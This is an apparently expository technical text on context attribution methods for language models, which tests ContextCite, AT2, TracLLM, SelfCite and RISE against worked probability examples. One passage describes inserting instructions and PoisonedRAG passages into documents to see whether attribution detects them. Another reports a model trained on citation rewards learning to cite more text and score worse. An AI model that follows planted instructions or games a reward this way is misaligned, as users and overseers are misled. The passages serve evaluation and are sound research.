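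In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both tests to evaluate ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They took up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, a set of news articles to summarize, and attributed each sentence of the responses separately. They tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations and removed the top one, three or five sources.

With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and more ablations could improve it. Its LDS was also high. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B also favored ContextCite. The LDS was lower when the sources were single words instead of sentences, perhaps because a statement depends on more sources when they are words, or because words depend more strongly on one another.

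Despite these averages, the linear fit can still be poor for a particular response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting a few ablations aside and checking whether the surrogate predicts their effects before trusting its scores.

### Learning to predict removals from attention

ContextCite fits a new surrogate for every response. In 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced AT2, which moves most of this computation into a training stage. AT2 uses attention weights, which a model already computes to determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights.

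Some heads are much more informative than others, so averaging all of them mixes useful weights with useless ones. In one example, the response gave the distance of a player's shortest field goal. One head had high weights on the distances of his field goals in the context, while two others had high weights on unrelated text.

AT2 learns a coefficient for each head. To score a source, it adds up each head's attention from the response to that source, multiplies the total by the head's coefficient, and sums the results over all heads:

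score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × attentionₕ(s)

AT2 learns its coefficients from random ablations, which block attention to a source's tokens instead of deleting the text. Training adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the response after ablation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite with 32 ablations would use the same number of passes to attribute 2,000 responses, so AT2 saves computation only if someone attributes more than 2,000 responses from the same model.

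After training, AT2 scored a response on Llama-3.1-8B in less than half the time of one forward pass. On that model and Phi-3.5-mini, it was about as accurate as surrogates fitted to each response with many ablations, even though average attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Training on general instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself. AT2 also worked when the sources included a model's written reasoning.

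Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten the context on HotpotQA. Answers were more accurate when the model generated them again from only the highest-scoring passages, and AT2 improved accuracy more than a surrogate with 32 ablations did. An AT2 score is still a prediction, because it is computed without removing any of the context. The scores could therefore be wrong for a response unlike the training examples, without any sign of a problem.

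### TracLLM and TokenShapley

TracLLM is a search method for long contexts. To find the five most important of 200 passages, it could start with ten groups of 20, score each group, keep the best five, and split each of them in half. Repeating this until every group contains one passage requires scoring about 60 groups. Any method based on removing or adding text can provide the scores.

Wang and colleagues also combined the scores differently. In the example about Alice and Charlie, adding a sentence has a large effect only if the other sentence is already there, so an ordinary average makes that effect look small. TracLLM averages only the largest effects, such as the top 20%, and if several methods have scored a passage, it takes the highest score. This makes it easier to find passages that matter in combination. However, the scores no longer estimate an average effect, and taking the largest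 values favors passages that score high by chance.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for individual tokens differently. For each token in the context, it stores the model's internal representation of the text just before that token. For a response token such as "1931", it looks up the stored representations most similar to that of the response's prefix. The one for the note's "The Velden bridge opened in" would probably be among them. The method then predicts the next token from the tokens that followed the matching texts, giving closer matches more weight.

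This vote is simple enough that each token's exact Shapley value can be calculated in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens. TokenShapley improved accuracy by 11% to 23% on two question sets where the task was to find the source of particular words. But its values are calculated from the vote, not from the language model's own probability of "1931". Text in the note could get a high value because it resembles the response, even if removing it would not change the model's output.

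### What agreement with removals can show

In 2026, Trinh and colleagues applied both standard tests to four of these methods. Their results on HotpotQA were:

| Method | Top-1 drop, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Llama 3 8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen3 8B | LDS, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.66 | 0.87 | 45.20 | 0.87 |
| AttriBoT | 23.29 | 0.76 | 92.24 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 22.32 | 0.71 | 88.65 | 0.81 |
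| TokenShapley | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.47 | 0.12 |

Trinh and colleagues argue that these tests favor methods that make the same assumptions. The top-1 drop is the leave-one-out score of the highest-ranked source, so no method can beat exact leave-one-out on it. The LDS measures how well a sum of scores predicts the effects of random removals, which is nearly what ContextCite optimizes. TokenShapley never measures removal effects, and its low results show that its scores don't predict them.

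The ranking can also change with the model. On Qwen3 8B, AttriBoT's top-1 drop was about twice ContextCite's, but on Llama 3 8B, ContextCite's was almost twice AttriBoT's. The Llama 3 result is unexpected because AttriBoT approximates a method that no other method should beat on this test. Either its approximations often missed the most influential sentence, or the two methods ran under different conditions.

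A high result on either test shows that a method predicts how a span's probability changes after a removal. It can't show that this change measures reliance, because both tests use the change as the correct answer. In the earlier example, the line "Keep it informal" affected the probability of "It" but not the probability of the year. A method that includes this effect in the line's score does well on both tests, even if a reader wants to know only where the year came from. A score of zero would also do well on both tests for a note whose content the model could have produced without it.

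Planted text provides a more independent check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into documents to change a model's answer, then checked whether ContextCite ranked the inserted text first. It did for 90% of a small set of handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of a small set of attacks using optimized character strings, and 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. In a similar test, Wang and colleagues reported that TracLLM found 89% of the false passages that the PoisonedRAG attack had inserted among the documents for one set of questions.

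In these tests, the experimenters know what text they inserted and what answer it was meant to produce, so they can identify a presumed cause without removal scores. The inserted text is not always the real cause, however. In one of the attacks on Phi-3-mini, the inserted characters were supposed to make the model refuse to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York. ContextCite gave its highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, and the model refused even without the inserted characters. The test counted this as a failure, although ContextCite was probably right. Planted instructions also tend to have one large effect, so success at finding them is weaker evidence that a method works on answers that combine several facts.

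### Necessity and sufficiency

A source is necessary for a span if removing it makes the span much less probable. It is sufficient if removing everything else in the context leaves the span about as probable. Leave-one-out tests only necessity. In the example about Alice and Charlie, both sentences are necessary, and neither is sufficient. If the note gave the opening year twice, either mention would be sufficient, so neither would be necessary.

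Trinh and colleagues measured both properties by the accuracy of answers to multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They compared accuracy with no context, with all six passages, with only a method's top-ranked passages, and with those passages removed. For Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest recovered all of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing them eliminated only 44% of the gain, so the other three must have contained much of the same useful information. A test of necessity alone would have made the top passages look much less useful.

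Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, express the two properties as log-probabilities and use them to improve the citations that a model writes. If C is the full context, E is the set of cited sentences and r is the statement, they define:

Prob-Drop = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)

Prob-Hold = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)

The question and the earlier part of the response stay in the input throughout. Prob-Drop measures necessity and is the log-probability drop for all the cited sentences together. Prob-Hold measures sufficiency and is close to zero if the cited sentences support the statement's probability as well as the full context does. When we add the two, log P(r | C) cancels out:

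Reward = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

If the model cites the first sentence of the note for "1931", the reward is ln(0.90 / 0.03), or 3.40. If it cites the sentence about the towers, the two probabilities swap and the reward is −3.40.

### Turning the scores into a training reward

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to cite sentences. For each statement in a response, they sampled up to ten sets of citations and kept the set with the highest reward. They then trained the model on 2,000 document-question pairs to prefer the responses with the selected citations over the originals. Neither step required human labels.

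The results were measured on LongBench-Cite, which covers five sets of questions and summaries. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement and whether each citation was relevant. Selecting the best citations raised the F1 score, which combines these two judgements, from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model instead raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1.

On the HotpotQA part of the test, they also selected citations by each half of the reward alone. The original model had an F1 of 64.1. Selecting by Prob-Drop raised it to 66.6, by Prob-Hold to 67.0, and by the sum of the two to 68.8. Always choosing the longest citations gave 65.1, so length explains little of the improvement.

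ContextCite scored 68.9 on the full benchmark with 256 ablations, but this isn't directly comparable to SelfCite's score. ContextCite had to find the important sentences in an ordinary Llama model's context without any proposed citations, while SelfCite chose among citations proposed by a model already trained to cite. The two methods can also be combined. Chuang and colleagues used ContextCite to create 11,000 training examples for another Llama model, which reached an F1 of 65.7. SelfCite's training and selection then raised this to 71.5.

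A reward of this kind is a proxy for good citations, and training can increase the reward without improving the citations. In the bridge example, citing only the sentence that gives the opening year gets a reward of 3.40. Citing all three sentences gets ln(0.90 / 0.01), or 4.50, even though the other two don't give the year. The reward is higher because removing all three leaves nothing in the context to suggest an older bridge.

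Chuang and colleagues saw a similar bias. The citations with the highest rewards were slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them directly learned to cite more text. Its average citation grew from 83.5 tokens to 152.9, and its F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below that of the original model. They prevented this by adding random nearby citations to the shorter, rejected examples, so length no longer distinguished preferred examples from rejected ones. With this change, the average length was 105.7 tokens and the F1 was 71.5.

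Even with the lengths balanced, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 also made the results worse. Citations grew to 195.2 tokens and the F1 fell to 64.4. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the model drifted away from the responses it was trained on and overfitted to biases in the examples.

They noticed these problems because GPT-4o's judgements provided a measure separate from the reward. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences support a statement, so the gains in F1 don't show that the model relied on those sentences. The reward is more closely related to reliance, but Trinh and colleagues warn against treating such scores as direct evidence of it when the model may already have learned the fact.

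## Repeated facts, prior knowledge and unnatural inputs

Suppose the user gives the model a second note about the Velden bridge that also gives the opening year as 1931. The model again answers, "It opened in 1931." Either note's sentence about the year is now sufficient for this answer, so removing just one hardly changes the probability of "1931". Neither sentence seems to matter, although the model would not have given that year without either of them.

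Even if every probability in this experiment is correct, the conclusion can be wrong, because a model that learned the year in training would show equally small drops. The opposite mistake is also possible. A removal can leave the model with broken or unusual text, and the probability may then fall for reasons unrelated to the missing fact.

### Two sentences that give the same year

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it. Suppose the probability of "1931" is 0.92 with both sentences, 0.90 with either one and 0.01 with neither. These three probabilities give four different scores:

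| Measure | Calculation | Score (nats) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | ln(0.92 / 0.90) | 0.02 for each sentence | Would the year become less probable if only this sentence were missing? |
| Adding one sentence | ln(0.90 / 0.01) | 4.50 for each sentence | Is this sentence enough on its own? |
| Removing both | ln(0.92 / 0.01) | 4.52 for the pair | Does the year depend on the two sentences together? |
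| Shapley value | (4.50 + 0.02) / 2 | 2.26 for each sentence | What is each sentence's fair share of the total? |

No single removal changes the log-probability by 2.26 nats, so the Shapley value divides credit but doesn't predict the effect of a removal. Each sentence's value also shrinks as more sentences repeat the same fact. If ten sentences gave the year and any one of them were enough, each would get about 0.45 nats, and a reader who ignored scores below 1 nat would miss all ten.

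The version of TracLLM that Trinh and colleagues tested gives each source its score when added alone or twice its leave-one-out score, whichever is higher. Each sentence would get 4.50 nats, which makes both easy to find, but the two scores add up to 9.00 nats, about twice the effect of removing both sentences.

A linear surrogate like ContextCite's gives each sentence a weight of 3.52 in log-odds. It predicts a probability of 0.64 with one sentence (the true value is 0.90) and 0.05 with neither (the true value is 0.01). Each prediction is off by 1.64 in log-odds, compared with 0.28 for the original note, so a poor fit can be a sign that sources overlap.

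When a search system supplies the context, documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap in content, so treating them as independent is unrealistic, according to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026). *MaxShapley* (2025) presents a method for dividing credit among the sources of a generated search answer. The method treats sources as competitors when their information overlaps and as partners when it is complementary.

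We can tell the two cases apart by subtracting the joint effect from the sum of the separate effects. Each of the two sentences about the bridge raises the log-probability by 4.50 nats when added alone, for a sum of 9.00. Adding both raises it by 4.52, so 4.48 nats overlap. For the sentences about Alice, Bob and Charlie, the difference is negative because the joint effect is larger than the sum. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses a related quantity, interaction information, to compare search components. It is positive when two components are redundant and negative when they provide useful information only in combination.

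A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, so testing them all takes a lot of computation. Grouping the sentences that state the same fact and treating them as one source is more practical. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which every AI agent has an identical clone. Leave-one-out fails there because the clone can always do the missing agent's work, and adding their two scores together doesn't fix this. The leave-one-out scores for the two sentences about the bridge likewise add up to only 0.04 nats, and an experimenter has to remove both sentences at once to find the 4.52 nats.

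Grouping can also miss a copy. The sentence "The town celebrated the bridge's fiftieth anniversary in 1981" contains neither "opened" nor "1931", but a model could use it to work out the year the bridge opened.

### RISE and the problem of crediting one copy

The RISE method is meant to keep repeated text from receiving extra credit. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* with the example of someone looking for a café. Person A tells them to walk two blocks and turn left, person B repeats this, and person C says to turn right. The walker turns left. Sengupta and colleagues say a good explanation should mainly credit A and give almost no credit to B and C.

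RISE measures how much information each part of the context provides about the output when the rest of the context is already known. If Cᵢ is one part, C₋ᵢ is everything else and T is the model's output, the score is:

RISE(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ) / Σⱼ I(Cⱼ; T | C₋ⱼ)

The numerator is the mutual information between Cᵢ and T, given the rest of the context. The denominator turns the results into shares that add up to 1.

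In the café story, this formula gives A a score of zero if A and B gave exactly the same advice, because anyone who knows B's advice already knows A's. B scores zero for the same reason. Sengupta and colleagues state in a corollary that two exact duplicates both receive zero attribution. C's score is also about zero, so nobody gets credit for the left turn.

The corollary also conflicts with their claim that adding redundant text leaves the scores of all the original parts unchanged. Suppose a context has one sentence that gives the opening year, and that sentence has a positive score. If we add an exact copy, the claim implies that the original keeps its score, but the corollary implies that its score falls to zero.

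Dividing each score by the total can make this problem worse. If both copies score zero and the line "Keep it informal" provides 0.001 nats of unique information, that line gets all the credit.

A score that depends only on what each part adds to the rest must be the same for exact copies. To credit only one copy, a method needs a rule for choosing between them, such as their order. If we scored each sentence given only the sentences before it, the first mention of the year would get 4.50 nats and the second 0.02, and the total would be correct. But reversing the order of the notes would reverse the scores, even if the model used both copies in the same way.

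Sengupta and colleagues also propose shortening long contexts by always keeping the recent text and adding the older parts that provide the most information beyond it. Their algorithm scores each older part given only the recent text, so two copies of a useful sentence get the same high score and it may keep both, although the researchers expect it to credit at most one of two near-duplicates. Scoring the candidates again after each choice would avoid this duplication.

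The experiments don't show that RISE has a clear advantage over simpler methods. In one test on 20 examples with repeated or paraphrased text, Sengupta and colleagues measured how much the scores split across duplicates (lower is better). RISE scored 0.50, attention 0.29 and leave-one-out, which removes parts one at a time, 0.73. Another breakdown in the same paper gives RISE values of 0.06 to 0.10. In a second test, on 30 prompts for GPT-2, RISE and leave-one-out had identical scores on both measures. This isn't surprising, because the paper's appendix writes the numerator of RISE as an average log-probability drop.

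### When the model already knows the year

A fact in the note can also be stored in the model's weights, as with the famous bridge. Suppose the note contains only one sentence about the opening year, but the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.85 without the note and 0.90 with the sentence. The drop in log probability is then ln(0.90 / 0.85), or 0.06 nats, even though the sentence states the answer outright. The drop could not exceed 0.16 nats for any sentence, because the probability can rise only from 0.85 to 1.

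When two sentences in the context state the same fact, an experimenter can remove both. A fact stored in the model's weights is much harder to remove, so Trinh and colleagues instead added knowledge to models that had less of it. They trained a copy each of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on cybersecurity documents with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Without any context, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B, which suggests that these copies had learned much of what they needed to answer the questions.

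Trinh and colleagues' dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions, each with six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents the trained copies had not seen. GPT-4o helped select the most relevant passages. It then joined the six in random order into one continuous text, and had been instructed to preserve every fact. The researchers scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

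After training, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell. These methods measure changes in the probability of the response, which depends less on the passages once the model has learned the facts. TokenShapley's scores, which come from the model's internal representations, changed only slightly.

### What the four metrics measure

Trinh and colleagues summarize their results with four metrics. The first, the base-model context attribution score, concerns only the original model. It combines the two accuracy-based measures described earlier, the sufficiency and the necessity of a method's top passages:

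BCS = √(sufficiency × necessity)

For TracLLM's top three passages on Qwen3 32B, the BCS is √(1.00 × 0.44) = 0.66. TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of the nine combinations of model and number of passages.

The second metric, cross-model context attribution consistency, compares a method's ranking of the passages on the original model with its ranking on the trained copy. It measures the overlap between the top passage in each ranking, then between the top two in each, and so on, giving each comparison half the weight of the one before. The results ranged from 0.34, for AttriBoT and TracLLM on Qwen3 8B, to 0.56, for ContextCite on Qwen3 32B. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so the lowest results are close to chance.

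Some of this disagreement may be noise. If a trained model can answer without any of the passages, all six scores will be close to zero, and small random differences will decide their order. LoRA training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the facts it teaches. Training another copy on unrelated documents would show how much the rankings change for that reason alone.

The attribution preservation score is the harmonic mean of the first two metrics, so a method needs to do well on both to score high. With three passages on Qwen3 8B, TokenShapley scored slightly higher than TracLLM, 0.47 to 0.45. TokenShapley's passages were less useful than TracLLM's, but its rankings changed less.

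The last metric, source separation precision, tests whether the scores reveal which passages the model was trained on. Trinh and colleagues reasoned that if a relevant passage gets a low score, the model probably already knows its content. They converted each method's scores into labels and counted the correct ones. Guessing would get half of the labels right, and the best method, TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, got 52%. Moving the cutoff between high and low scores didn't help.

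The choice of questions partly explains this result. The experiment used only questions that the trained copy answered correctly without context and the original model didn't. On these questions, the trained copy needs none of the six passages, so removing an unfamiliar passage should have as little effect as removing a familiar one. The labels also apply to documents, not facts, and an unfamiliar document may state something that the model learned from a familiar one. The experiment does show that we can't tell from a low score where the model learned a fact, but a method that measured dependence perfectly would probably fail the same test.

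### How many questions lie behind the numbers

The paper gives no sample size for its main results table, and the values for Llama 3 8B suggest a small one. For ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, every sufficiency and necessity score is 0.25, 0.38, 0.50, 0.63 or 0.75, all multiples of one eighth rounded to two places. We would see this pattern if the full context gave the model a net gain of only eight correct answers, and a single question would then move a score by 0.125.

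The accuracies without context also suggest that the results don't cover all 1,987 questions, because 42.2% and 76.6% match 27 and 49 correct answers out of 64. The scores for Qwen3 8B all fit multiples of 1/43, and its accuracies of 53.8% and 96.8% match 50 and 90 correct answers out of 93. These are inferences from rounded numbers, and other sample sizes are possible, but the pattern would be a strange coincidence if the results covered the full set.

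Such scores can be unstable. For TracLLM on Llama 3 8B, removing the passage it ranked highest eliminated 75% of the benefit of the context, but removing its top two eliminated only 38%. If the net gain from the context was eight answers, the two results differ by three answers. The rankings of methods on this model therefore deserve little weight. The general drop in scores after training is more convincing because it appears for three methods and has a simple explanation.

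### Is a low score a mistake?

Trinh and colleagues treat the low scores as errors. They hold that a passage that contributes to a correct answer should score high even if the model already has the knowledge in its weights, and they judge contribution by whether the passage helps the model answer correctly. Their example is a passage stating that the command df.append() works in version 1 of the software library pandas. If a model already knows this, a system that discards low-scoring passages could lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

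By contrast, Cohen-Wang and colleagues think that if a model makes a statement from what it learned in training, an attribution method should indicate this by not attributing the statement to any part of the context.

If reliance means counterfactual dependence, the score of 0.06 nats correctly shows that the model barely needed the sentence. Someone who wants evidence for the year is looking for corroboration, which the score doesn't measure. A low score doesn't show that the sentence is irrelevant or that the model ignored it.

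A few more forward passes can separate some of these cases. The table shows the probability of "1931" under four inputs, leaving out the granite towers for simplicity:

| The sentence is | Full context | Sentence removed | Sentence alone | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only source of the year | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| one of two sources of the year | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| a source of a year the model knows | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
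| irrelevant | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column shows whether the model learned the year in training, and the third shows whether the sentence is enough without the rest of the context. The method works poorly when the model has learned the year, because a sentence that gives the year and a sentence about traffic lanes will produce almost the same four numbers. To test whether such a model uses the sentence, the experimenter has to change the sentence's content.

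### What deletion does to the rest of the text

Deleting even a single sentence can affect more than one fact. Without its first sentence, the original note starts with "It carries two lanes of traffic", and nothing shows what "It" refers to. The remaining sentences also move closer to the start of the input. Part of the 3.40-nat drop could come from these changes.

Deleting single words disrupts the text more. In *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), removing "is" from "This movie is great" leaves "This movie great". Such inputs can be out of distribution, meaning unlike the text the model saw in training. Importance scores may then reflect how the model behaves on impossible or nonsensical inputs, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains.

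*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image model that correctly detected a brain tumor in a scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the model's prediction to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. An attribution method would have credited those parts with helping the model find the tumor.

They call this kind of distortion missingness bias and measure it by how far the overall mix of predictions shifts after random removals. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions, replacing up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". The bias varied with the fraction removed. This matters when comparing attribution methods, because leave-one-out removes one sentence from a context of 98, while ContextCite removes about half the sentences.

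### Measuring how unnatural the inputs are

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared several ways of replacing tokens on two versions of Gemma-2b. One was a general chat model, and the other had extra training to classify sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. They changed 10% to 50% of the tokens in 200 sentences. They counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences.

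They also trained three other language models as editors. An editor fills in the missing words so that the sentence stays fluent but should get the opposite label. The table shows the share of changed sentences that were out of distribution, with ranges across three methods of choosing the tokens:

| Change to the tokens | Model trained for the task | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
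| Marker for an unknown word | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Marker for a hidden word | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocking attention to the tokens | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Rewriting by two Pythia editors | 0.4–1.3% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Rewriting by a GPT-J editor | 0.7–2.0% | 6.4–10.9% |

For the chat model, placeholders were even less natural than deletion. The choice of replacement also affected conclusions about attribution methods. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked six methods by how few tokens each had to change to flip the model's label. On the chat model, the rankings agreed well across the three editors but poorly across the other kinds of replacement.

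These percentages come from a small model and from sentences with up to half their words changed. Deleting a whole sentence from a long document should give a model a much more natural input than those altered sentences. The results are still a reason to avoid placeholders with chat models unless a test shows that they are harmless.

A low probability also doesn't prove that an input distorts the attribution scores. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) takes a more direct approach by comparing five ways of replacing the same tokens. Any difference in the model's accuracy must therefore come from the replacements.

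### Choosing a replacement

For the Velden bridge, suppose an experimenter changes the first sentence of the note in four ways. The original probability of "1931" is 0.90, and the table shows the drop for a model that doesn't know the year and for one that does:

| Change | Text in place of the first sentence | Drop if the year is unknown (nats) | Drop if the year is known (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
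| Deletion | none | 3.40 | 0.06 |
| Placeholder | "[removed]" | 3.81 | 0.12 |
| Neutral replacement | "The Velden bridge crosses a river." | 3.11 | 0.06 |
| Counterfactual replacement | "The Velden bridge opened in 1948." | 6.80 | 1.28 |

The neutral sentence keeps the text about the same length and still names the bridge, so "It" makes sense. The drop with the neutral sentence is 0.29 nats smaller than the drop from deletion, and this difference is an estimate of how much of the deletion effect came from damage to the text. Neutral sentences are harder to write than they seem. For example, "The Velden bridge crosses a motorway" would hint at a later opening year.

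The counterfactual sentence is the most natural of the four, but it also supports the answer 1948. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes "deletion", the loss of information, from "spoofing", the insertion of misleading information. The drop of 6.80 nats includes both, so it overstates the effect of losing the original sentence.

A counterfactual replacement shows whether the answer follows the text. For the model that learned the year in training, deletion lowers the log-probability by only 0.06 nats, but changing the year lowers it by 1.28, so the model responds to the year in the sentence. This doesn't prove that it took "1931" from the original sentence, because a model might rely on what it learned in training when the text agrees and follow the text when the two differ.

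The experimenter can depend less on any one replacement by using many and averaging the probabilities. *Finding Structure in Language Models* distinguishes two ways of drawing them. The first is to draw replacements that fit the rest of the input, so a note that mentions granite towers would tend to get earlier years. The second is to ignore the rest of the input, which is simpler but can produce odd combinations. A language model could write the replacements, but if it learned about the bridge in training, it may write "1931" again and restore the fact the experimenter wanted to remove.

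Another option is to train the model on inputs with text removed at random. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* reports that this makes such inputs much less out of distribution, whatever replaces the removed text. But the newly trained model is not the one that wrote the response, so its scores describe a different model.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the original model as it is and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each, with values chosen so that predictions on damaged inputs match the predictions on intact ones as closely as possible. This reduced the bias and often worked better than retraining. For attribution, the method could correct too much, because a perfect match would mean that removing a source never had any effect. The matrix has one row and one column for each possible answer, so it is small for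 a medical question with four options but would need 10 billion entries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting at that scale.

### Removing irrelevant text of the same length

Some of the drop may come from the disturbance itself, whatever replacement an experimenter uses. A control experiment can estimate how much. Suppose that removing an eight-word sentence from a long context lowers the log-probability of a span by 0.30 nats. The experimenter then removes other eight-word sentences unrelated to the span, one at a time, and scores the span again after each removal.

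If 19 of these removals give drops between −0.10 and 0.12 nats, the sentence with a drop of 0.30 stands out. If it were no different from the others, it would have the largest drop of the 20 only 5% of the time. If removing some of the irrelevant sentences also gives drops of 0.30 or more, the result is not evidence that the model relied on this sentence in particular.

The control sentences should resemble the source in position and form as well as length, since removing text near the start of the input shifts everything after it. The experimenter should choose them by reading them, because picking the sentences with the lowest attribution scores would make the control drops small by design. Sengupta and colleagues, for example, compare removing the two highest-scoring parts with removing the two lowest. This tests whether a ranking predicts the effects of removal but doesn't show how much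 an ordinary removal disturbs the model.

Keeping the question out of the comparison is also important. In one of Sengupta and colleagues' examples, removing parts of the prompt one at a time gave the question 92% of the credit. Almost any answer becomes improbable without the question, so the 92% is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh included a similar control by having their editors also change tokens chosen at random. They masked tokens until the label changed or they reached 50%. On the model trained to classify movie reviews, with one of the Pythia editors, random choice required masking 44.6% of the tokens on average. Choosing tokens by the size of their gradients reduced this to 33.5%, but KernelSHAP, a well-known attribution method, needed 44.1%, almost the same as random choice. Without the control, the KernelSHAP result might have looked meaningful.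 For the chat model classifying news articles, no method was consistently better than random choice.

Matching the length doesn't control for every kind of damage. Removing the first sentence of the bridge note also removes the name that "It" refers to, while removing the sentence about traffic lanes leaves the rest of the note intact. The neutral replacement tests for the effect of losing the name, so the two controls work best together.

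## Exact wording and the answer it expresses

A source can pass both controls and still have almost no effect on the year in the answer. Suppose the user's message also contains the line "Refer to the bridge as 'it'". With this line, the model usually answers, "It opened in 1931." Without it, the model usually writes, "The Velden bridge opened in 1931." The note stays in the input both times, so the model nearly always gives the same year:

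| Response | Probability with the line | Probability without it | Drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.48 |
| Other wordings that give 1931 | 0.36 | 0.90 | −0.92 |
| All responses that give 1931 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Forced scoring measures the first row, but a reader who wants to know where the year came from needs the third. The probability of a wording is the probability of the answer multiplied by the share of that answer's responses that use the wording. "It opened in 1931." makes up 62.5% of the responses that give 1931 with the line, and 5.3% without the line. In logarithms, the drop of 2.48 nats is the sum of 0.01 for the answer and 2.47 for the choice of words.

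Changes in the answer's probability and in how the answer is worded can also cancel. Suppose the only source for the opening year is an old newspaper report, which also makes the model write more formally. With the report, 90% of responses give 1931, and one in ten of those reads "It opened in 1931." Without it, 10% give 1931, and nine in ten of those use that sentence. The sentence has a probability of 0.09 in both cases, so removing the report doesn't change its log-probability, although the answer's log-probability drops by 2.20 nats.

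### Surface form competition

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so different wordings of the same answer split the probability of that answer between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect and studied it in multiple-choice tests, where researchers often take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. In one question, about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. A wrong option such as "puddle" can then have the highest probability of the listed options. Similarly, when the question was which nation in North America is the most populous, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

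One remedy divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, an easier set.

The log-probability drop similarly divides by the probability without the source. If a wording is rare both with and without the source, the penalty for rarity cancels. The drop is misleading only when the source changes the wording's share of the answer, as the line about "it" does.

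Later work found that competition matters less in some tests than Holtzman and colleagues supposed. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when competition cannot change a model's choice. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, all other texts share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of them meant "puddle", its total would be only 0.45. When models trained to follow instructions saw the options and two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of their choices. In the strongest models, the division usually lowered accuracy.

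The wording of the options still matters. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it. When the models chose options by probability, the English model with 1 billion parameters scored 5.3 points higher on ARC-Easy than the Spanish one. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored almost the same, 33.1% and 33.2%.

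Janeiro and colleagues then replaced each correct option with whichever of its paraphrases the model found most probable, which raised accuracy by about 8 points. They take this as evidence that many errors come from mismatched phrasing. However, part of the gain must come from giving the correct option more chances to score highly, because doing the same for only the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Their method, ParaEval, therefore gives every option the score of its highest-scoring paraphrase. They found the same sensitivity to phrasing in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

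### Scoring only the decisive tokens

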